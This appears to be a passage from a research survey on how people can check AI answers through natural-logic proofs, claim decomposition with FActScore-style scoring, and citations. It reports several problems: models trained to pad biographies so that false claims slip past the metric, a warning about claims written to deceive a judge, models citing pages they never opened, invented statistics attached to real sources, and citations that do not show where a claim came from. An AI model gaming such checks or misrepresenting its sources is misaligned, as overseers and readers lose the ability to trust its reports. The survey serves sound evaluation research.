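The most recent benchmark results for the format appear to be from 2024 and come from models far weaker than today's. Larger models will probably write better proofs. On the scientific claims, Strong and colleagues' method scored 42% with the smallest Llama 2 model and 60% with the largest. It is unclear whether the format's accuracy would also get closer to that of direct answers, because direct answers improve with better models too.

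### What forward prediction measures

Both human tests of these proofs used forward prediction, in which people guess the model's verdict. Krishna and colleagues recruited 15 people, mostly researchers and doctoral students in computing, who didn't know how the labels determine the verdict. The test covered 60 claims, and each person saw 24 items, half with a ProoFVer proof and half with only the five retrieved evidence sentences. The researchers replaced the relation names with plain English such as "Evidence span contradicts the claim span".

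| Model's verdict | Correct guesses with proof | Correct guesses with evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 91.67% | 73.33% |
| Refuted | 86.67% | 70.00% |
| Not enough information | 66.67% | 65.00% |
| All | 81.67% | 69.44% |

The proofs barely helped when the verdict was "not enough information". People often filled in the missing information from their own knowledge and guessed "supported" or "refuted".

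Aly and colleagues compared proofs from QA-NatVer and ProoFVer in a smaller test, in which six graduate students made 120 judgments on 20 claims. The students correctly guessed the system's verdict from 90% of QA-NatVer's proofs and 76.9% of ProoFVer's. They also agreed with one another more often about QA-NatVer's proofs.

These results show that people can read the proofs but, as with any forward-prediction test, not that they can tell a right verdict from a wrong one. ProoFVer is wrong about a fifth of the time on FEVER, so a reader who predicted its verdicts perfectly and believed them all would be wrong just as often. Krishna and colleagues chose claims on which three systems gave the same verdicts, "though not necessarily the correct ones", and didn't report separate results for right and wrong verdicts.

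Forward prediction can penalize readers for judging a claim correctly. If the *Psych* proof had been in the test, a careful reader would have seen two phrases that conflict with the evidence and answered "refuted". That verdict is right, but it would have counted as an error because the model's output was "supported".

The second study also suggests that people easily overlook bad labels. The students rated the plausibility of ProoFVer's proofs at an average of 4.16 on a five-point scale, although in other judgments on the same 20 claims, more than a third of ProoFVer's labels were marked wrong. The sample is small, and the students may have been rating each proof as a whole, but a high plausibility rating is weak evidence that the labels are correct.

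To test whether people can check these proofs, researchers would have to include both right and wrong verdicts and ask participants to judge the claims themselves.

### Claims that do not fit

The Eiffel Tower example is harder for these systems than it looks because natural logic can't express ranges of dates, as Krishna and colleagues found. One false claim was that North Vietnam existed "from 1934 to 1940 and at no other time", while the evidence gave the years 1945 to 1976. ProoFVer compared the start and end years separately and labeled both pairs as alternations. The first alternation moved the automaton to "refuted", and the second moved it to "not enough information". A system that handled the evidence about the tower in the same way might refute the true claim because 1925 is neither 1889 nor 1930.

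The North Vietnam case also shows that a claim with two mistakes can look less wrong than a claim with one. The verdict can also depend on the order of a claim's parts. Aly and Vlachos consider the claim that the Spanish district "had three municipalities and a population larger than 12,000". It has four municipalities, so the automaton moves to "refuted". The population is right, but its label is forward entailment, which changes the verdict to "not enough information". If the population came first, the verdict would be "refuted". TabVer avoids this by splitting the claim into separate statements and refuting the whole claim if any of them is false.

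Numerical claims can be hard to check even when no arithmetic is involved. If someone scored 101 goals, the claim that he scored a hundred may be acceptable on social media but wrong in a scientific article, so two careful checkers could choose different labels. TabVer also accepted too many wrong numbers. When Aly and Vlachos added 1 to the numbers in claims it had correctly labelled as supported, it still labelled 36% of the altered claims as supported, compared with 63% for the unconstrained classifier.

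In other cases, the system can label the pair correctly but can't show the reasoning. "Not all birds fly" means the same as "Some birds do not fly", but natural logic has no rule for deriving one from the other. As Aly and Vlachos point out, a proof can only match "not all" with "some do not" and label them equivalent. The proof doesn't help a checker who doesn't already see why the two phrases are equivalent.

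Claims that depend on several sources are harder still. ProoFVer can move between evidence sentences that mention the same person or thing, but it was right on only 67% of claims that needed more than one sentence, compared with 82% of the rest. MacCartney and Manning's method has no general way to combine separate facts. Aly and colleagues add that natural logic handles cherry-picked evidence poorly, since each quotation may be accurate while the selection is misleading. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues more generally against relying on valid logic alone.

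Some newer work drops the phrase labels and checks whole steps with formal logic. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) trains a model whose conclusions enter the proof only if a program can show that the premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false. The program also traces which steps the final answer depends on, so the model gets no credit for irrelevant ones. Formal logic can express date ranges and the rule about birds, but it brings back the translation errors that natural logic was meant to avoid.

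## Splitting an answer into separate claims

Many fact-checking systems split whole answers much as TabVer splits single claims, but they don't write a proof. They turn an answer into a list of short claims that a checker can look up one at a time. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with a name.
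3. Search for evidence about each claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a verdict or score for the whole answer.

Suppose a strong model writes: "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. Gustave Eiffel's company built it, and it opened in 1889. It was the world's tallest structure until 1940." The first four steps might produce this list:

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Does the source support it? |
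|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. | Yes |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower. | Yes |
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | Yes |
| The Eiffel Tower was once the world's tallest structure. | Yes |
| The Eiffel Tower remained the world's tallest structure until 1940. | No, until 1930 |

Checking this list takes less skill than checking an entailment tree or a natural-logic proof, because the checker doesn't have to decide whether one line follows from another. But it still takes judgment to decide first which claims the text makes, and then how to combine the verdicts on them.

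### FActScore and what came after it

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, scored an answer by the share of its claims that a chosen source supports:

FActScore = (number of supported claims) ÷ (number of claims).

The paragraph about the tower scores 4/5, or 80%. A model's overall score is its average over the questions it answers. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. The last assumption fails here for someone who wants to know whether the tower was still the tallest in 1935, because only the fifth claim answers that question, and it is false.

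Min and colleagues tested the score on biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. Freelancers checked biographies of 183 people, each containing about 26 to 41 claims, for about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and the search-based system PerplexityAI 71.5%. Two freelancers checking the same text agreed on 88% to 96% of the verdicts, depending on the system. This agreement is encouraging for the format, although two people can agree on a wrong verdict.

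An automated version estimated these overall scores with an error below 2%. It was much less reliable on single claims, but wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in an average. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three automated methods on 786 claims, comparing their verdicts with the majority verdict of three people who could search the whole web.

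| Method | Where it looks for evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore did worst mainly because it used only one page. It rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because its page on the actor Lanny Flaherty didn't mention the director. SAFE (2024) searched more widely and added the step that rewrites each claim to stand alone. BAFE is Zhao and colleagues' own method.

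FActScore and SAFE are now used mostly as baselines. Their successors keep the same basic procedure but change individual steps. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and *CREDENCE* (2026) lists newer split-and-check systems such as FASTFACT and AFEV. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. The most recent work trains the model that splits the answer.

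### From many verdicts to one

The percentage of supported claims is useful for comparing models, but a checker has to accept or reject the whole answer. Under a strict rule, the checker accepts an answer only if every claim in it is supported, and long answers rarely pass. Zhao and colleagues found that 94.5% of the claims in GPT-4o's 100-word biographies were correct, but only 90.5% in its 500-word biographies. At the lower rate, a biography with 60 claims would contain about six errors.

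The strict rule also multiplies the checker's own mistakes. Suppose she judges each claim correctly 95% of the time and her mistakes are independent. The probability that she accepts an answer whose n claims are all true is

0.95^n,

which is 90% for two claims, 66% for eight and 31% for 23. Splitting the same text more finely therefore makes her reject more true answers, unless the smaller claims are easier to judge. She will also let fewer false answers through, but partly because she wrongly rejects true claims in them.

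Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, measured how combining verdicts by rule affects accuracy. They gave six models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models judged each second sentence whole and then claim by claim. The combined verdicts were less accurate than the whole-sentence verdicts for all six models, by 2 to 9 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 81.9%.

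The separate verdicts were still useful as a warning, because a checker who sees them contradict the model's judgment of the whole sentence has a reason to look more closely. Llama 3 8B's verdicts on the parts were consistent with its judgment of the whole sentence 88% of the time when that judgment was correct, but only 41% of the time when it was wrong.

### A test on real rumors

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting complicated claims helps a model judge them. They used 399 rumors posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. A language model split the rumors into 1,169 sub-claims, which the researchers reviewed. Three doctoral students labeled the sub-claims true, false or unverified, using news articles from within two days of the event. They also marked the fewest sentences that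 justified each label. The students' chance-corrected agreement was 0.81 on 300 sub-claims that more than one of them labeled.

The judge was Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized reasoning model, which decided whether each whole rumor was true or false. The researchers left out rumors that had never been settled, nearly a third of them. They varied both the evidence and the sub-claim verdicts that the model saw. The evidence was either the full set of articles, repeated after every sub-claim, or only the sentences the students had matched to that sub-claim. The model saw the students' verdicts, its own earlier verdicts, or none.

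| Evidence | Verdicts on sub-claims | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumor not split | None | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Repeated | None | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Repeated | Students' | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Matched | None | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Matched | Students' | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Matched | Qwen's own | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| Repeated | Qwen's own | 0.434 | 0.441 |

Splitting clearly helped only when the model had both the matched evidence and the students' verdicts. The model then corrected about two earlier mistakes for every new one it made. Without the verdicts, macro-F1 was 0.078 lower, which put it below the score for unsplit rumors. Balanced accuracy stayed slightly above the unsplit score, so it is safer to say that splitting didn't help without the verdicts than that it did harm. With repeated evidence, the students' verdicts made almost no difference.

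Most of the gain therefore depends on someone having already checked the sub-claims correctly. The matched evidence also came from that work, because the students picked the sentences that justified their labels. A non-expert facing a new rumor has neither the correct labels nor the matched evidence. The last row is closest to her situation, and there the model's balanced accuracy was below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Qwen had caught only 31% of the false sub-claims, and most of the sub-claims it called false were not false.

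The last two rows come from a smaller test with 240 sub-claims, and their scores varied more between runs, so the 0.596 is weak evidence that a model's own verdicts can help. A more cautious model's verdicts led to scores of 0.584 with matched evidence and 0.442 with repeated evidence, about the same as with Qwen's verdicts. These results give little support to Akhter and colleagues' argument that a cautious judge, which often answers "unverified", does less damage than one that guesses.

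The best score was also surprisingly low, at only 0.627. If a rumor is true exactly when all its parts are true, correct verdicts on the parts should nearly determine the verdict on the whole rumor. One possible reason is that a third of the sub-claims were labeled "unverified". Another is that the labels for whole rumors came from an older dataset, so they may not always match the students' labels for the parts.

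The researchers also tested splitting on two other collections of claims, with repeated evidence and no verdicts on the sub-claims. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, splitting lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact, macro-F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725, which could be chance.

### Why studies of splitting disagree

Some studies report gains from splitting and others report none, partly because they make different comparisons. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared split claims with unsplit ones, checking both against an evidence document that was already provided. Splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed results for specialized checkers, but it multiplied the cost by two to four.

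The studies with clearer gains compare one way of splitting with another. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, define a claim's atomicity as

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim),

so a claim with one fact scores 0 and a claim with four facts scores 2. Different models judged most confidently at different sizes, and one small Llama model did best with two facts at a time. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a system to decide when to stop splitting. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with standard splitting methods. They rewarded the system for making the judging model more confident, because confidence tracked accuracy closely in their data. That would be a risky reward if a strong model were writing claims to deceive the judge.

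Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, rewarded their splitter both for correct final verdicts and for claims that a reader could understand and check alone. Their 8-billion-parameter model reached an average macro-F1 of 71.8% across six tests.

| Splitting method | Average number of claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' system | 1.7 | 65.9% |
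| Magomere and colleagues' trained splitter | 8.1 | 71.8% |
| VeriScore's instructions | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| FActScore's instructions | 22.9 | 65.5% |

The best results came from the middle of the range, which is consistent with the arithmetic of the strict rule. But the systems differed in more than the number of claims, since Lu and colleagues' system split whole answers and the others split single sentences. A 2024 study by Hu and colleagues, as summarized by Akhter and colleagues, also found that the benefit depends on how a system splits the text and assigns evidence to the pieces. Magomere and colleagues cite the same line of work for the point that splitting too finely can do harm.

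Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that the splitting method changes the score even when the text stays the same, which is a more basic problem. They applied several methods to biographies of 500 people by 12 models. On average, one method produced 42.3 claims per biography that were actually in the biography, while another produced 20.0.

Their example is the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was English and not a food critic. If a splitter produces "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", both claims are false and the sentence scores 0%. If it produces four separate claims, two are true and the sentence scores 50%. Under the strict rule, the sentence fails either way.

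People don't agree on the right split. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), Schmidt, Keim and Dennig had people and models split German administrative documents, and they still disagreed substantially after several revisions of detailed guidelines. One of their examples is "The dog was brown and very tall", which could count as two facts or three, depending on whether the dog's existence is counted as a fact.

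The studies suggest that splitting helps most when it improves the search for evidence. A search for the whole paragraph about the Eiffel Tower might miss a page that says when the tower's record ended, while a search for the last claim should find it. In MiniCheck's test and in the repeated-evidence tests, the evidence was fixed, so splitting couldn't improve it. In *FACTS & EVIDENCE*, Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches the web separately for each claim, and its performance dropped sharply when they removed the splitting step. The pieces also have to be a size the checker can judge reliably, or her mistakes will cancel out the benefit.

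### Padding the list

A score based on the share of true claims rewards a model for adding easy ones. If the paragraph about the Eiffel Tower also stated that the tower exists, is a structure, has a height, is in a city and is in Europe, its score would rise from 80% to 90%, even though the 1940 date would still be wrong.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of each of two models. One version wrote biographies full of obvious statements, and the other kept repeating facts that were likely to be true. The researchers scored the biographies with FActScore alone and then with Core, their filter for such claims.

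| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Text from GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies but gave the reader almost no information. Padding could also hide deliberate errors. In some biographies, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims false and then added obvious or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

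Core gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is:

weight = −log P(claim, given obvious facts about the topic).

A claim that the obvious facts make 99% likely has a weight of about 0.01, and one they make 5% likely has a weight of about 3. Core then discards claims that the obvious facts imply. From the rest, it picks a set in which no claim implies another, choosing the one with the greatest total weight. This also stops a model from hedging. A model that doesn't know how a coin landed could otherwise score 50% by stating both "heads" and "tails", but with Core it scores 0%.

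A checker who follows the strict rule doesn't need this filter to reject a padded answer, since one false claim is enough. The padding still takes time to check and makes the false claim harder to find.

### Claims cut off from their context

A claim that is clear in its paragraph may be impossible to check on its own. Zhao and colleagues give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can verify without knowing which film it was. When Boonsanong and colleagues examined 30 of their system's mistakes, they traced 27% to badly formed claims, including some that had lost their context. One claim read "It is traditionally used to manage conditions such as edema", with no mention that "it" was Java tea. Failed searches caused 53% of the mistakes, and wrong judgments caused the remaining 20%.

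Splitting causes more serious problems when a claim loses its qualifying words but still reads well. Suppose an answer states that some guidebooks wrongly call the Eiffel Tower the tallest structure of 1935. A poor splitter could produce "The Eiffel Tower was the tallest structure of 1935", and the checker would reject a true answer. Magomere and colleagues try to prevent this by having their splitter identify attributions, negations, and causal and temporal links before it writes any claims.

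A splitter that rewrites claims to restore their context may also correct errors in them. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes an answer that gives the wrong birth date for Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter replaces it with the right date, the checker will confirm the claim and accept the wrong answer.

Huang therefore trained models to check the splitter's output for three things: whether the claims together cover the original text, whether the text supports each claim, and whether the claims overlap. The models were 99% accurate on examples generated in the same way as their training data, but only 83% and 72% accurate on two older collections of sentence pairs. A person can do a simpler version of this check by reading the list of claims next to the original answer, so the tool has to show both.

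### True claims in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) showed in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* that each separate claim taken from a false story can be true. In one of their examples, Mike is violent toward Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The deceptive version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence. Each event happened, so a checker who looks them up one by one will accept them all.

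Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each with four deceptive versions. To make these, a language model divided the summary into events and retold them in a false order. The researchers controlled the difficulty by the share of event pairs that were out of order:

shuffle degree = (pairs in the wrong order) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2),

where n is the number of events. Moving Amy's outing to the front puts two of the three pairs in the wrong order, so the shuffle degree is 0.67. In the hardest versions it was between 0.05 and 0.15. Two annotators reviewed 200 of the deceptive versions and found that nearly all of them changed the story's meaning but kept its events.

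Zheng and colleagues measured how often an automated checker scored a correct summary above a deceptive one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Checker | All versions | Hardest versions |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore did no better than guessing. The same model did much better when it read the whole text, so the splitting caused the failure here. DoveScore, the researchers' own method, also splits the text but lowers the score when the events are out of order, and it only matched the model that read the whole text. These were small models. Current ones would probably do better at reading whole texts, but a stronger model can't recover the order of events from a list of claims that leaves it out.

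The deceptive stories do contain false claims, such as that the outing came before the violence. FActScore's list leaves these out because they concern how two events relate. A splitter could add them without making the list much longer. A story with ten events would need nine extra claims to specify the whole order, each stating that one event followed the one before. This wouldn't help when the order is right but the story wrongly implies that one event caused the next, or when every claim is true but the answer leaves out an important fact, as in the argument that the Eiffel Tower was "probably still the tallest" in 1935.

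### Showing the claims to people

Boonsanong and colleagues built their tool for ordinary readers. A user pastes in a text, and the tool colors each sentence red, orange or green according to a credibility score. Below each sentence, the user can see its separate claims, the web passages found for each claim, and a model's explanation of whether each passage supports the claim. The tool also labels each source by type, such as news, blog or government website. A user who distrusts blogs can exclude them, and the tool recalculates the scores.

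The score is the share of retrieved passages that support the claims, with every passage counting equally. Sentences that score at least 0.6 turn green. If two of three passages gave the same wrong date for the end of the Eiffel Tower's record, a sentence containing only that claim would score 0.67 and turn green. The user would have to open the passages to see that one contradicts the claim.

On about 1,000 answers by ChatGPT and Llama 2, the tool had F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.87 for detecting sentences with factual errors. Boonsanong and colleagues do not report measuring whether people who use the tool accept fewer false claims or notice when its verdicts are wrong.

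Some evidence suggests that people need help with long answers. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), an AI judge with fact-checking tools agreed with the correct labels more often than human annotators did. The paper suggests that people suffer from fatigue and time limits, and cites earlier work in which an assertive tone skewed how many errors people perceived. A list of short claims might reduce both problems, but could also give people more to read. Akhter and colleagues leave that question to future research.

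## Answers with citations for each statement

A list of separate claims shows a checker what to verify, but she still has to find the evidence. An answer with citations also shows her where to look.

This format predates ChatGPT. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) cited web pages, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) quoted its sources word for word. As *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now all provide links or citations, so this is probably the only one of the four formats that most people have used.

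### Links, quotations and character ranges

A citation can point to a whole page, reproduce a passage, or give the passage's exact position in the source.

| Variant | What the checker gets | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Link | A web page or document | Find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the statement |
| Verbatim quotation | The words that should support the statement | Confirm that they are genuine, judge whether they are enough, and look up their context |
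| Character range | The position of those words in a stored copy of the source | Judge whether they are enough and read what surrounds them |

A citation that only links to a source leaves the checker the most work. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the main effort in verifying a research report is tracing which passage supports which sentence. If a link about the Eiffel Tower's record leads to a 40-page history, the checker has to search all of it before concluding that the date isn't there.

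A genuine quotation saves a non-expert from having to find the supporting passage in the source. A program can check that a quotation is genuine by searching the source for the same words. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and attach a quotation to every claim. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed such a check, but only 69% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

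A character-range citation gives the start and end positions of a passage, such as characters 5,210 to 5,294 of a document. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Citations API supplies citations of this kind. Software can use these positions to copy the passage directly from the source, which rules out misquotation, and to highlight it there so that the checker also sees the surrounding sentences. The passage may still be the wrong one, or too short to support the whole statement.

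### Citation precision and recall

Suppose a strong model makes four statements about the Eiffel Tower and cites three sources.

| Statement | Source cited | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1889. | A | Yes |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it. | A and B | Yes, both do |
| It was the world's tallest structure until 1940. | C | No, C gives 1930 |
| Visitors can go up to three levels. | None | No source to check |

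*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing a citation that have adequate support from the sources they cite:

precision = (supporting citations) ÷ (all citations) = 3/4 = 75%

recall = (statements their citations support) ÷ (statements needing a citation) = 2/4 = 50%

Low citation precision wastes the checker's time or misleads her, while low citation recall leaves her with statements to research herself. An audit should measure both, because a model could reach perfect precision by correctly citing a source for only its easiest statement.

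Definitions vary. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls precision "citation accuracy" and pairs it with "citation thoroughness", the share of possible correct citations that an answer includes. In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, of which four are correct. Comparing every statement with every source gives ten pairs in which the source supports the statement. Accuracy is therefore 4/7, or 57%, and thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Leaving out a second source for a statement that already has a good one lowers thoroughness, but it matters little to a checker who needs only one.

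### How often the source supports the statement

Onweller and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write research reports with citations. A program then fetched each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the statement. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
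| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, links worked at least 94% of the time and cited pages were relevant at least 80% of the time. The cited pages supported the claims 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. For the three open-source models, the range was 24% to 51%, and these models often failed to produce a cited report at all.

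A checker who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject has learned little about whether the page supports the statement. Rasheed and colleagues attribute this to search methods that rank pages by their similarity to a claim. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" brings up pages that mention both, including any that report no benefit.

Support also fell when Onweller and colleagues let two of the models do more research. As the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. The samples may have been small, since Claude's percentages at 50 calls are consistent with a sample of only 49 citations, but the decline was fairly steady for both models. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models lose track of which source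 contained which fact.

Three scoring choices could make these support rates look worse than they are:

- The judge scored a statement as unsupported if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't contain it, or if the judge was uncertain.
- When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. A model that meant to cite a source only for the last sentence would lose points on the others.
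- The relevance judge saw only 5,000 characters of each page. The description of the support judge mentions no such limit, but if it had the same one, it would have missed any evidence further down.

The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand but didn't measure how much these choices lowered the scores. The support rate is best read as the share of statements for which the judge found clear support on the cited page. The other statements may still be true. The number of queries is also unclear, because the paper gives 130 but several models' success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 and would fit 30.

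Other audits also found many unsupported statements. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. They summarize citation accuracy as 40% to 80%, but GPT-5's ordinary web search scored 31%, while its deep research mode scored 79%. Their automated judge's verdicts correlated at 0.62 with human ones, so individual verdicts are uncertain. Some results are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's research mode had a citation accuracy of 58%, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements reportedly had no support in any source it listed.

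Error rates also depend on whether whole responses or individual statements are counted. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. Whole responses fail more often because a single unsupported statement makes the whole response fail.

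### Where the citations go wrong

A bad citation doesn't mean that the model invented the statement. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source research systems in which several AI agents pass information along. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report. For each badly cited sentence, the researchers compared the orchestrator's output with the material it had received. If the orchestrator had used that material correctly, they repeated the test on the agent before it, until they found where the error began. They distinguished four errors:

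- *Hallucination*: the material the agent received doesn't support the sentence.
- *Uncited input*: the sentence relies on material that arrived without a citation.
- *Uncited output*: the material had a citation, but the agent left it out.
- *Insufficient citations*: the agent kept only some of the citations the sentence needs.

Citation recall was 59% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors began with the orchestrator, and about 70% of those were lost or incomplete citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which a reader can't open. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, made worse errors, 95% of which were hallucinations. It often attached an invented statistic to a real source that didn't contain it.

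In each case, the reader sees a statement that its citation doesn't support. If she rejects every such statement from AI-Q, she will reject many that the system had evidence for, but if she accepts them from TrajectoryKit, she will accept invented numbers.

Some of these errors are easy to prevent. Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator passages from the sources in place of the researchers' notes. In a separate test, they added an instruction not to use information without citations. Each change raised recall from about 65% to 70% on 50 queries. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the passages and to 91% with the instruction. The automated judge's labels in the error analysis matched those of human reviewers on 76% of 50 sentences, so the shares of each error type are approximate.

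A citation that supports its statement may still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't show where the model got the statement. A 2026 study by van Dort and Heuss, also summarized in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, examined the inside of one model and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the statement's source. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 14% to 53% of claims by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that the systems retrieved but didn't cite. A checker therefore can't treat the citations as a complete record of what the system consulted.

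### Results for newer models

Studies of more recent models show that some of the same problems remain. They measure different things from these audits, so we can't tell from them whether support rates have risen since.

In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. The figure was 76% for GPT-5.4 and 78% for GPT-5 Mini, the best result. Nearly all of Opus 5's other quotations supported part of the claim. For example, the quotation "opened in 1889" would support only part of a claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and kept its record until 1930.

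The researchers usually found the missing support in the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, and adding those quotations raised its figure to 85%. Quotations are supposed to save the checker from opening the source, but she would still have had to open it for most of Opus 5's claims.

Many models also cite pages they haven't opened. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 225 facts that had changed since its training. In 54% of the cases where it searched the web, it opened no page and relied on the snippets in the search results. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited in research reports, and that Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%.

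In Walters and colleagues' test, the cited page contradicted only 2.6% of Luna's answers. This looks much better than the earlier audits, but it is a narrower measure, because a page that doesn't mention the fact can't contradict the answer. A second test, which covered Luna and several open-weight models, is more useful to a checker. When the models gave an outdated answer to a question that asked for a source, the page they cited contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases, so opening the link would usually have exposed the mistake.

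### Whether readers open the links

Most readers don't open the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. Only about 1% of their visits to pages with a Google AI summary led to a click on a source it cited. The study counted only the first three sources, and many participants probably had no particular reason to doubt the summary.

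People don't check references much more often when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates used nine chat systems and judged whether the answers were accurate. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. The sample is far too small to rank the systems, but the low rates are consistent with the browsing data.

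*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations make people trust an answer more. The 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants' citations were random links from other people's questions. Trust averaged 7.7 out of 10 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five.

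The study provides only weak evidence for the claim in its abstract that even random citations increased trust. After adjustment for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random ones raised it by only 0.13, which is small given the margins of error. The only direct comparison between random citations and none showed no significant difference, and it covered only answers whose citations people had checked.

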